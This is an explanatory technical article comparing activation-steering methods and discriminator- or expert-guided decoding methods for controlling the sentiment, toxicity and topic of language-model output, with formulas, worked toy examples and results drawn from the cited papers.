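# Activation steering and discriminator-guided decoding compared on sentiment, toxicity and topic control

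## What does it mean to control an attribute of generated text?

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text that has a chosen property, called an attribute, without making the text worse in other ways. A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. A program generates text by drawing one word after another from those estimates. Common test cases for control are sentiment (whether the text sounds positive or negative), toxicity (whether it is rude, hateful or threatening) and topic.

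A model trained on web text might continue the prompt "The film was" with praise, a complaint, an insult to the director or a remark about the running time. Someone who wants positive sentiment needs something like "a delight from the first scene". Someone who only wants low toxicity would also accept "a bore, and an expensive one", which is negative but not abusive. If the set topic is politics, "banned two weeks before the election" will do, whatever its sentiment. A method can therefore do well on one attribute and badly on another, since detoxification only has to avoid toxic text, while sentiment and topic control have to produce text of a particular kind.

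The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the goal as P(X | C), the probability of a text X given control conditions C. It also requires the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied. Its example of failure is the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" to someone who wants to grow tomatoes, which is on topic but barely English. This requirement makes the task hard, because without it anyone could make "The film was" continue positively by forcing the word "great" at every step.

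Two families of methods attempt this without changing the model's weights. Activation steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when making a prediction. Guided decoding re-weights the next-word probabilities with a signal from a discriminator (a classifier or reward model that scores how strongly a text shows the attribute) or from expert models, which are language models trained on text with or without the attribute. With prompting, the user instead asks for the attribute in words or examples, but Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that this has limited reliability. Fine-tuning builds the attribute into the weights, but according to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), it requires substantial data and resource-intensive retraining for each new attribute.

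### From prompt to next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model generates text one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each drawn token becomes part of the context for all later ones, so a small change in the probabilities at the start of a sentence can determine how the rest of it goes.

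The model's direct output is a list of logits, one unnormalised score uᵢ per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution; a lower value concentrates probability on the tokens that already lead. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced under the name nucleus sampling, instead cuts the distribution off. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to one, and gives everything else zero. With invented logits and a vocabulary of just four tokens, "The film was" might look like this:

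| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 1 with top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 47% | 66% | 51% |
| long | 1.5 | 29% | 24% | 31% |
| terrible | 1.0 | 17% | 9% | 19% |
| purple | 0.0 | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Holtzman and colleagues use the cut-off to exclude the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but whose combined probability is too high. They blame this tail for the nonsense that unrestricted sampling can produce. In one of their examples, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues a story about unicorns in the Andes. Unrestricted sampling drifts into nonsense about cattle, while a search for highly probable text keeps repeating the name of a Mexican university. Comparisons of control methods have to account for temperature and p, because changing either can by itself alter how often odd or abusive words appear.

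Guided decoding works on the logits in the table. At T = 1 and with no cut-off, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to every other token by about 2.7. For "great", this raises the probability from 47% to 71% and shrinks the others in proportion. A guided decoding method needs a way to choose, at every step, which tokens to boost and by how much.

### Inside the model

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a long vector (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers never overwrite the stream, so they can cancel earlier information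 only by adding its negative.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: at the word "was", a head can pick up information from the position of "film" and add it to the stream at "was". Many heads run in parallel, each on a small slice of the stream, often 64 dimensions wide. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding (W below) converts the final vector into logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out what follows from all this addition. Apart from some rescaling,

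logits = (embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs) · W

Since the model's own components work by adding vectors to the stream, an experimenter can add one too, and its effect depends heavily on where it is added. A fixed vector v added after the last layer shifts the logits by v · W, again ignoring rescaling, so it raises or lowers each token's logit by the same amount in every context. If v is added at a middle layer, it passes through all the later heads and feed-forward networks, whose response depends on the rest of the text. The same vector might then favour "great" after "The film was" and "warmly" after "She greeted him".

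### Reading an attribute off the activations

To find out whether activations carry information about an attribute, researchers train a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a classifier that maps a model's internal representations to some property of the input. For sentiment, they run positive and negative film reviews through the model and save the residual-stream vector h for each review at one layer, say at the last token. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that w · h + b is above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones, and test the classifier on held-out reviews. This classifier is linear, so its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and w is the direction perpendicular to that surface.

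There is a cruder way to get a direction: average the vectors of the positive reviews, average those of the negative reviews, and subtract. The result, μ₁ − μ₀, is the mean difference, and many steering vectors (the directions that activation steering adds during generation) are of this kind. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set it against the Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for a linear classifier:

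w = C⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here C is the covariance within each class, which measures how much reviews of the same sentiment vary. Suppose the positive reviews in the sample happen to be slightly longer, but length varies widely in both groups. The mean difference then partly reflects length. The discriminant gives length little weight, because a feature that varies so much within each class predicts the label poorly.

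A probe that classifies well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which probes could recover a linguistic property from models' activations even though the models were trained on data where the property didn't help with the task.

### Signal source and point of application

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from Bayes' rule. For a text x and an attribute a,

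p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

An ordinary language model gives p(x), the probability of a text x. Controlling an attribute a also requires a stand-in for p(a | x), a signal of how well the text fits the attribute. This signal can come from the model's own activations or from an outside network, and it can be applied to the activations or to the logits. These two choices are independent, but comparisons of steering and guided decoding usually vary both at once.

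Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, changes a model's activations using a signal from inside the model. It subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the difference to the residual stream. GeDi and DExperts, two guided-decoding methods, use an external signal to change the logits. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) points out that they need separately trained language models and extra passes through them at every step.

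The remaining combinations also exist. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SASA, which fits a linear toxicity classifier to the model's own activations and uses it to adjust the logits of candidate tokens. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) does the reverse with TIDE. An outside scorer rates the toxicity of a completion, and the program nudges the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream, until the score falls.

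| Source of the signal | Acts on activations or embeddings | Acts on logits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | SASA (Ko and colleagues) |
| An outside network | TIDE (Saglam and Kalogerias) | GeDi, DExperts |

The Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues is hard to classify as either activation steering or guided decoding. It changes the model's activations by following a gradient, which comes from a single-layer classifier on top of those activations for sentiment and can come from a plain word list for topics. Turner and colleagues count it as an early form of activation engineering, whereas Ko and colleagues list it among decoding-based strategies. Saglam and Kalogerias cite SASA under both decoding-based control and latent-space steering. These classifications aren't exactly mistakes, since some of the labels describe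 where the signal comes from and others describe where it acts.

Scores are harder to interpret when the source of the control signal is confused with the place where it is applied. If activation addition beats DExperts in some test, the model's own activations may carry a better signal, or activations may be a better place to intervene, and the test cannot separate these explanations. Comparing SASA with a method that adjusts logits using an external reward model is more informative about the signal's source, since both act on logits. An internal signal can still depend on supervision. SASA needs texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and even the pair "Love" and "Hate" is a label of sorts.

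### When is a separate discriminator unnecessary?

An outside discriminator is one more network to train, store and run. It may be redundant if the language model already represents the attribute in a form that its generation uses. Ko and colleagues adopt roughly this hypothesis for toxicity, on the view that a large model already encodes context well, so its own representations can serve as a reward model.

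There is direct evidence that language models represent sentiment internally and that this representation affects their output. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) derived a sentiment direction from a few dozen adjectives in template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible". They then prompted a model with the start of a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction to the residual stream. The completions became steadily more negative while staying mostly coherent. When they removed the direction from a model that was classifying real film reviews, the model lost most of its above-chance accuracy. These experiments provide stronger evidence than a probe can because they change the activations and observe the effect on the output. However, the models were small, with under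 three billion parameters.

A single direction also captures only part of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares activations for positive and negative versions of the same events, written in different tones and for different readers. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, one direction was common to all the conditions, but it accounted for less than a third of the squared length of a typical difference between positive and negative activations. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Some presumably reflects only the different words used in the two versions, so the figure does not mean that a steering vector misses two thirds of sentiment. It does suggest that the activations for good and bad news differ in more than one way, and that a single vector changes only the common part.

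The phrase "in a form that its generation uses" matters because the best direction for detecting an attribute can differ from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions from a regularised version of the discriminant to the mean difference. They tested each direction as a detector and as a steering vector, holding constant how much steering disturbed unrelated text. For sentiment and truthfulness, in all three models they tried, the best detector was not the best steering vector, and directions nearer the mean difference steered better. So the right direction depends on where the signal is applied. SASA's classifier has the covariance-adjusted form, which suits it because it only has to score candidate tokens. The same vector added to the residual stream would probably steer less well than the plain difference of means, though Sadeghi and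 Becker did not test toxicity.

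## How do external classifiers and expert models guide decoding?

Dathathri and colleagues state Bayes' rule for a whole text, but a language model draws one token at a time, so guided decoding needs a version of the rule for the next token. Write s for the text so far, x for a candidate next token and a for the attribute. The probability that x comes next and that the text has the attribute factors in two ways:

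P(x | s) · P(a | s, x) = P(a | s) · P(x | s, a)

The last factor, P(x | s, a), is the distribution to sample from: the next token, given that the text has the attribute. P(a | s) is the same number for every candidate, so it drops out when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one. That leaves

P(x | s, a) ∝ P(x | s) · P(a | s, x)

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the text will have the attribute if x comes next, and a discriminator has to estimate it. Most methods also raise the second factor to a power ω, the control strength:

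new P(x) ∝ P(x | s) · P(a | s, x)^ω

This adds ω · log P(a | s, x) to each candidate's logit. Setting ω to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule.

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The film was", and that a sentiment classifier has scored each continuation for positivity:

| Next token | Base probability | Classifier score | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
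| great | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| awful | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

For "great", the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing by the sum of the three products, 0.41, gives a probability of about 0.44. Doubling the strength squares the classifier's ratios. "Great" scores nine times as high as "awful", so the odds between them shift by a factor of 9 at strength 1 and 81 at strength 2. "Fine" also becomes less likely relative to "great", although it is mildly positive, and at strength 10 "great" would have about 97% of the probability. Strong control therefore makes text more uniform as well as more positive.

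The derivation gives no reason for any exponent other than 1. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that they could easily add such an exponent, but they leave it out because it departs from Bayes' rule. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) call it ad hoc for the same reason in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. Most other methods still include a similar adjustable number because it lets users trade fluency for control.

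### Scoring candidates with a classifier

An ordinary sentiment classifier estimates P(a | s, x) poorly because it was trained on finished reviews, and a fragment such as "The film was great" may continue "until the second scene". To train FUDGE's classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text at every possible point and give each fragment the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of ten tokens yields ten training examples, from one to ten tokens long, all labelled formal. The resulting classifier estimates how likely the completed text is to have the attribute.

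At each generation step, the language model produces its logits and the program keeps the 200 most probable tokens. The classifier scores the text so far with each of these tokens appended. The program then adds the logarithm of each score to the token's logit, applies the softmax and samples the next token.

Predicting the finished text matters most for topic control. Yang and Klein defined each topic by a list of words and trained a small recurrent network on ten million texts from GPT-2 Medium to estimate whether a given word would appear later on. For a list of N words they added

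(λ / N) · Σⱼ log P(wⱼ appears later | s, x)

to each logit, with λ = 4, which roughly corresponds to asking for four of the listed words. With the topic set to space, one text began with a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list, but it made "Earth", which was, more likely to follow. A cruder baseline gave listed words a fixed bonus whenever they could come next, and it often just repeated them.

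The method can be no better than its classifier. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) trained a FUDGE classifier on texts with toxicity scores and used it to guide OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in their dataset, average toxicity fell only from 0.375 to 0.355. In a separate test on gender stereotypes, where the classifier had 792 training examples, FUDGE had no measurable effect. The candidate limit is another weakness, because re-weighting the 200 tokens won't help if none of them leads to text with the attribute.

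Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, keep this design but change the score and make it cheaper to compute. Their method, RAD, adds a reward ρ between 0 and 1 directly to the logits of the k most probable tokens:

new logits = z + β · ρ

FUDGE adds the logarithm of a probability, which has no lower limit, so a score close to zero can rule a token out. In RAD, the reward can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e^β. With the three classifier scores above as rewards and β = 2, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, a much weaker shift than the classifier produced at strength 2. The same strength setting can therefore have different effects in different methods. Deng and Raffel used β values from 10 to 300 to reduce GPT-2's toxicity.

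The reward model is a GPT-2 Small with its output layer replaced by a single number. For toxicity, Deng and Raffel trained it on two million online comments with toxicity labels from 0 to 1, and for sentiment on Amazon and film reviews. Like FUDGE's classifier, it learns from unfinished text, but errors on longer fragments count for more:

loss = Σₜ t · (rₜ − r̂)² / Σₜ t

where rₜ is the prediction after t tokens and r̂ is the label of the whole text. The model is one-directional, meaning that its activations at each position depend only on earlier tokens. Appending a candidate leaves all the previous activations unchanged, so the program can store them and process just the new token. For a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates per step, and leaving the prompt aside, this means 400 tokens instead of 4,200.

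RAD's results depend on k, the number of candidate words it can choose from. When Deng and Raffel steered negative prompts towards positive continuations at β = 60, 53% of the continuations were positive with k = 20 and 64% with k = 50. The larger k also allowed less likely words, which raised perplexity from 25 to 39. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a scoring language model, and a lower figure usually means more fluent text.

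Deng and Raffel found another weakness when they moved the same reward model from GPT-2 Large to Meta's LLaMA models. At β = 100, it cut expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) from 0.384 to 0.148 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.338 to 0.221 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They suspect this is because LLaMA's tokeniser splits text differently from GPT-2's, so the reward model may have received token sequences unlike its training data. They did not test this separately, but they recommend using a reward model from the same family as the base model.

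### Language models as discriminators

A classifier that reads one candidate at a time would need tens of thousands of passes to score a whole vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on labelled texts with a control code, such as "positive" or "negative", in front of each. The result is a class-conditional language model, which gives the probability of a text under either code. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

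P(positive | s, x) = P(s, x | positive) / [P(s, x | positive) + P(s, x | negative)]

Since one pass covers the whole vocabulary, a single pass with each code is enough to classify all the continuations at once.

Because the two codes share a training set, comparing them also cancels out much of what the texts in that set have in common. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the comparison raises the word's probability little. Krause and colleagues tested this by continuing the openings of book chapters. Human raters thought 55% to 61% of the positive text generated directly from the class-conditional models resembled a film review, compared with 2% when the same models guided GPT-2 XL. For negative text, the share with guidance was higher, at 7% to 16%.

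The full method has several further parts. Krause and colleagues divide each log-probability by the length of the text and multiply it by a learned scale, which made results more reliable across lengths. They set ω to 30, and they drop tokens with low classification scores unless too little probability would remain. They also train the model partly as a classifier, with the loss

λ · (language-modelling loss) + (1 − λ) · (classification loss)

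The training data were IMDb film reviews for sentiment, comments from a Jigsaw toxicity competition, and AG News articles in four topics. For topics, each article was paired with the code "true" and a topic name that fit it, or "false" and one that didn't. This let the model guide text towards topics absent from training, such as "climate" and "education", though it did so less well after long prompts.

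When GeDi was used for detoxification, some texts stopped mid-sentence. An unfinished text can always turn toxic later, so the classifier could be confident that a text was non-toxic only once it had ended, and ending early probably earned a better score. Krause and colleagues fixed this by manually adding a bias that treats text as non-toxic by default. They also tuned GeDi for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, with a repetition penalty, so later comparisons that use random sampling run it under different conditions.

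Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use a pair of language models without turning their outputs into class probabilities. One, the expert, is fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, on text without it. The method adds their difference in logits to those of the base model:

new logits = z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

Equivalently, it multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability, raised to the power α. In the three-token example, these ratios are 4, 1 and 0.25. The last two columns show GeDi's rule applied to the same ratios at the first generated token, without its length scaling and filter.

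| Next token | Base | Expert ÷ anti-expert | DExperts, α = 1 | DExperts, α = 2 | GeDi's class score | GeDi's rule, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| fine | 0.30 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| awful | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

GeDi's rule is gentler because it turns a ratio r into r / (1 + r), which never exceeds 1. A token with a ratio of 1,000 gets hardly more weight than one with a ratio of 20. GeDi's score also covers the whole text so far, whereas the DExperts ratio covers only the next token. If earlier words made the positive code 100 times as likely as the negative one, the three class scores would be 0.998, 0.990 and 0.962, and the guidance would almost disappear. Dividing by length counteracts this but also reduces the influence of each new token, which may partly explain why GeDi needs an exponent as high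 as 30.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their own tests that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate a class. This is plausible given the arithmetic, but their GeDi and DExperts models also differed in size and training, so the tests don't isolate the effect of how the probabilities are used.

For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that none had. For sentiment, they used about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They set α to 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. Even with only about 650 toxic comments, DExperts lowered toxicity roughly as much as GeDi did.

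The expert matters more for sentiment control than for detoxification. In one variant, Liu and colleagues used the base model as the expert and only steered away from the anti-expert. This still worked well for toxicity, where the model only has to avoid the wrong text. It failed on the hardest sentiment cases, where only 4% of continuations of strongly negative prompts came out positive, compared with 36% for the full method. Steering away from negative text apparently does too little to steer the model towards positive text.

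DExperts also tends to miss kinds of toxicity that its anti-expert has not learned. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran it on GPT-2 Small with models trained on Jigsaw comments. At their settings, every continuation of ordinary web prompts scored below 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 98.5% of continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements without slurs or profanity. The gap is small, and the ToxiGen continuations could be 50% longer, which left more room for toxic text. But automatic toxicity scorers often miss this sort of hate speech, so the true gap may be larger. Surana and colleagues also had to lower α from 2.0 to 1.5 and penalise repetition to get natural text.

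### Sending a classifier's gradient into the activations

PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model, starts from the same rule but never multiplies the two probabilities. It uses the discriminator's gradient, which shows how each activation would have to change to raise the attribute score. The activations in question are keys and values, which attention heads store for every earlier token. A key determines how much later positions draw on that token, and a value is the information they receive from it. If H stands for all the stored keys and values, Dathathri and colleagues compute a change ΔH by repeating the update

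ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size and γ controls how far the program normalises the gradient. After three to ten updates, the language model runs again with the altered keys and values, and the program draws the next token from the new logits. The procedure repeats for each token. PPLM needs much deeper access to the model than the methods above, because logits alone don't provide a gradient.

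Dathathri and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on the Stanford film reviews and a similar toxicity classifier on Jigsaw comments. The sentiment classifier has only about a thousand parameters per attribute. Topic control can use a word list, which needs no training. The attribute score is then the logarithm of the listed words' total probability.

Following the gradient too far produces text that scores well on the classifier but makes no sense. PPLM limits this by penalizing the difference between the altered and original next-token distributions, and by taking a weighted geometric mean of the two, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one. These measures don't always suffice. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make text positive, average perplexity was 142, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2, because a few outputs had degenerated completely.

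The full version of PPLM uses gradient updates and also generates several texts, keeping the one with the best classifier score. Human raters found the target sentiment in 19% of plain GPT-2 texts. Selecting the best of several plain samples raised this to 42%, gradient updates alone raised it to 40%, and the two together raised it to 74%. A sentiment comparison with PPLM therefore depends heavily on whether PPLM includes the selection step.

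In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting activations was more effective than re-weighting the output distribution. For topics, their evidence came partly from a baseline that used a word list to re-weight the output directly. Raters found 36% of its texts on topic, against 48% for PPLM. Two years later, Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the same seven topics with GPT-2 Medium. FUDGE also acts only on the output distribution, yet raters judged 74% of its texts to be on topic, against 45% for PPLM, which this time ran without the selection step. The earlier baseline probably lost because its signal covered only the next word, not because it re-weighted the output.

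### Guidance without a separate discriminator

FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts and RAD all need at least one additional trained network. PREADD, the method of Pei and colleagues, needs none, because it compares the language model with itself under two prompts. Let r be a prefix that describes an attribute. The prefix changes the log-probability of each token by

d = log P(x | r, s) − log P(x | s)

and PREADD uses log P(x | s) + α · d as the new logit. At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, at α = 2 it doubles the effect of the prompt, and a negative α reverses it.

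The reversal is useful because prohibitions work badly on base models. When Pei and colleagues prefixed ordinary prompts with a sentence saying the text contained no threats, stereotypes or profanity, the average toxicity of OPT-6.7B's continuations rose from 0.152 to 0.200. PREADD instead uses a prefix saying the text is toxic and sets α to −1. This lowered toxicity from 0.152 to 0.134 on the same prompts, and from 0.375 to 0.299 on the most toxic ones. For sentiment, the prefix describes the text as very positive or very negative, and α is 2.

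With a negative α, PREADD has the same form as DExperts without its expert, except that it creates the anti-expert by adding a prefix to the prompt instead of by fine-tuning. It needs no labelled data, but the result depends on the wording of the prefix and how strongly it changes the model's output.

Language model arithmetic, from Dekoninck and colleagues, generalises this kind of combination. Its formulas add and subtract the log-probabilities of several models, where M is the base model and C a classifier:

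| Method | Formula | Source of the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | M + C | A trained classifier |
| DExperts | M + αM⁺ − αM⁻ | Two fine-tuned language models |
| PREADD | (1 − α)M + αM_prefix | The base model with a longer prompt |

Dekoninck and colleagues derive the formulas from an optimisation problem. They look for the next-token distribution P that minimises a weighted sum of its distances from the given distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. A positive weight λᵢ pulls P towards Qᵢ and a negative one pushes it away. For constant weights with a positive sum, the solution is

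P = softmax( Σᵢ λᵢ log Qᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ )

This gives the control strength a meaning that Bayes' rule could not, as the importance of staying close to one distribution or far from another. The division by the sum of the weights is easy to overlook. One of their examples writes a fairy tale with the formula M_child − 0.6 M_adult, in which both terms are the same model with different prompts. The weights sum to 0.4, so the solution is actually 2.5 log M_child − 1.5 log M_adult, a much stronger push than the 0.6 suggests. In the three formulas of the table the division has no effect. (A classifier term counts as zero in the sum, because its definition subtracts the distance from a uniform distribution.)

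Language model arithmetic needs a discriminator only for some formulas. Prompted copies of one model are enough for many purposes, and a user can add a classifier where an attribute is hard to describe in words. When a formula adds log-probabilities, a token that is very unlikely under one model stays unlikely in the sum unless the other model has a very large weight. For such cases, Dekoninck and colleagues provide a union operator, which takes the higher of the two probabilities for each token and then rescales the results.

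### When the control strength is too high

Every method in this family can trade fluency for control, but the loss of fluency can be sudden or gradual. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe "attribute collapse", in which fluency drops rapidly beyond a critical control strength and the text becomes unusable. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency in DExperts for α up to 3.4. RAD also degraded gradually. With k = 20, increasing β from 10 to 300 lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.265 to 0.099 and raised perplexity from 12.5 to 20.

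Part of the difference probably comes from which tokens remain available. DExperts applies top-p sampling to the base model before adding the expert and anti-expert logits, so even with an extreme α it samples only from tokens that were already reasonably likely under the base model. RAD's limit of 20 candidates has a similar effect. Pei and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary with PREADD, which tended to produce degenerate text when α was above 2.5 or below −2.5 because nonsensical tokens could receive large boosts. They suggest cutting off the tail of the distribution before applying the control.

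Zhong and colleagues attribute ungrammatical output to an imbalance between words that express the attribute and the ordinary words that hold a sentence together. In their example, the prompt is "The painting" and the target is positive sentiment. A positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" a probability of 0.03, while a negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Without length scaling, GeDi's formula converts these probabilities into class scores of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". At a strength of 10, the guidance would favour "good" over "of" by a factor of about 7,000, pushing the model towards the ungrammatical "The painting good".

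Before comparing the probabilities from the positive and negative models, Air-Decoding replaces each probability p with −1 / ln p, which preserves their order but brings them closer together. The class scores become 0.667 and 0.46, and at a strength of 10 the factor falls from 7,000 to about 40. Both models are the frozen GPT-2 with a learned prefix, a short series of trained vectors in front of the text. Air-Decoding therefore needs labelled data and some training, but no second network. In Zhong and colleagues' sentiment experiments, perplexity stayed within a stable range as the strength increased.

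The compression makes the class score less informative for rare words. Suppose an insult has a probability of one in a million under a non-toxic prefix and one in ten thousand under a toxic one. Its uncompressed class score is 0.01, which is strong evidence against the word. After compression, the score is 0.40, not far below the 0.50 of a neutral word. The control strength would have to rise from 1 to about 18 to suppress the insult as firmly as before, relative to the neutral word.

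## How does activation steering work, and how does it differ from guided decoding?

Guided decoding scores the text again at every step and re-weights the candidates for the next token. Activation steering, in its basic form, does most of its work in advance. An experimenter runs the model on a few contrasting texts, computes a steering vector v from the activations, and adds it to an activation h while the model generates:

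h ← h + c · v

The number c is the control strength. The added term does not depend on what the model has written, so it is just as large when the text is already positive as when it has turned abusive. Steering methods differ mainly in how they compute v, where they add it and how they set c.

### One pair of prompts

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream just before a chosen layer. Subtracting one record from the other gives a vector for each token position. The program then runs the user's prompt up to the same layer, adds the difference at chosen positions, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation:

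h(user's prompt) ← h(user's prompt) + c · [h("Love") − h("Hate")]

If the program adds the difference at the start of the prompt, the difference affects later tokens only when their positions attend to the altered ones. This can be enough to reverse the meaning of a text. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful".

A vector from a single pair of prompts also reflects incidental differences in wording. For example, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" line up only at the first word. At the second position, the program subtracts the activation for "do" from the activation for "talk", and that difference has little to do with weddings.

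Turner and colleagues choose the layer and c by trial and error, and c is usually below 15. They describe the middle layers as the most effective, but when they tried a wedding vector at every layer of GPT-2 XL, its effect peaked at layer 6 of 48. In other tests they added the same vector at layer 16. The best layer may depend on the vector and on how the experimenter measures its effect.

### Choosing attention heads with probes

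Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes the outputs of selected attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models more truthful. They built 5,918 question-answer pairs, labelled true or false, from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and stored every head's output at the last token. They then trained a linear probe for each of the model's 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83% of held-out pairs correctly.

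The program ranks the heads by probe accuracy and shifts only the top K. For each of these, with output z,

z ← z + α · σ · θ

where θ is the steering direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the control strength. Scaling by σ adjusts the shift to each head's normal range. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along θ, then α = 15 moves them by 3. Li, Patel and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head far outside its normal range, but the 48 heads are less than 5% of the total. At higher strengths, the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is truthful but useless.

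They tested two directions for θ: the probe's weight vector, and the difference between the mean outputs for true and false answers. With α tuned separately for each, the mean difference raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to only 34.8%. ITI therefore uses its probes to choose where to steer and the mean difference as the steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker later found that the mean difference also worked better for sentiment.

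The method needs little data. Li, Patel and colleagues tuned their settings with 81 questions, and they report that as few as 40 samples are enough to find useful heads and directions. The shift is the same at every position, so a developer can store it in the model as a bias term, with one constant vector per layer.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to toxicity. It took θ from pairs of toxic and non-toxic paraphrases, set α to 5, and shifted between 5 and 36 heads depending on the model. The number of heads affects the strength of control as much as α does. In one test on Mistral-7B, shifting 18 heads instead of 10 raised perplexity from 9 to 72.

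### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, returns to the residual stream but replaces the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They append the letter of each answer in turn, record the activation a at that letter, and average the differences over N questions:

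v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

The two texts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so the content of the question largely cancels out. If the matching answer is A about as often as B, the average also cancels the difference between the letters themselves.

During generation, the program adds the vector at one layer and at every position after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition may change only a few positions at the start, so its influence probably weakens as the text grows. Panickssery and colleagues scale the vectors for different behaviours to the same length so that multipliers are comparable across behaviours. Their open-ended examples use multipliers of 2 and −2. They kept the range small because larger values made the text worse.

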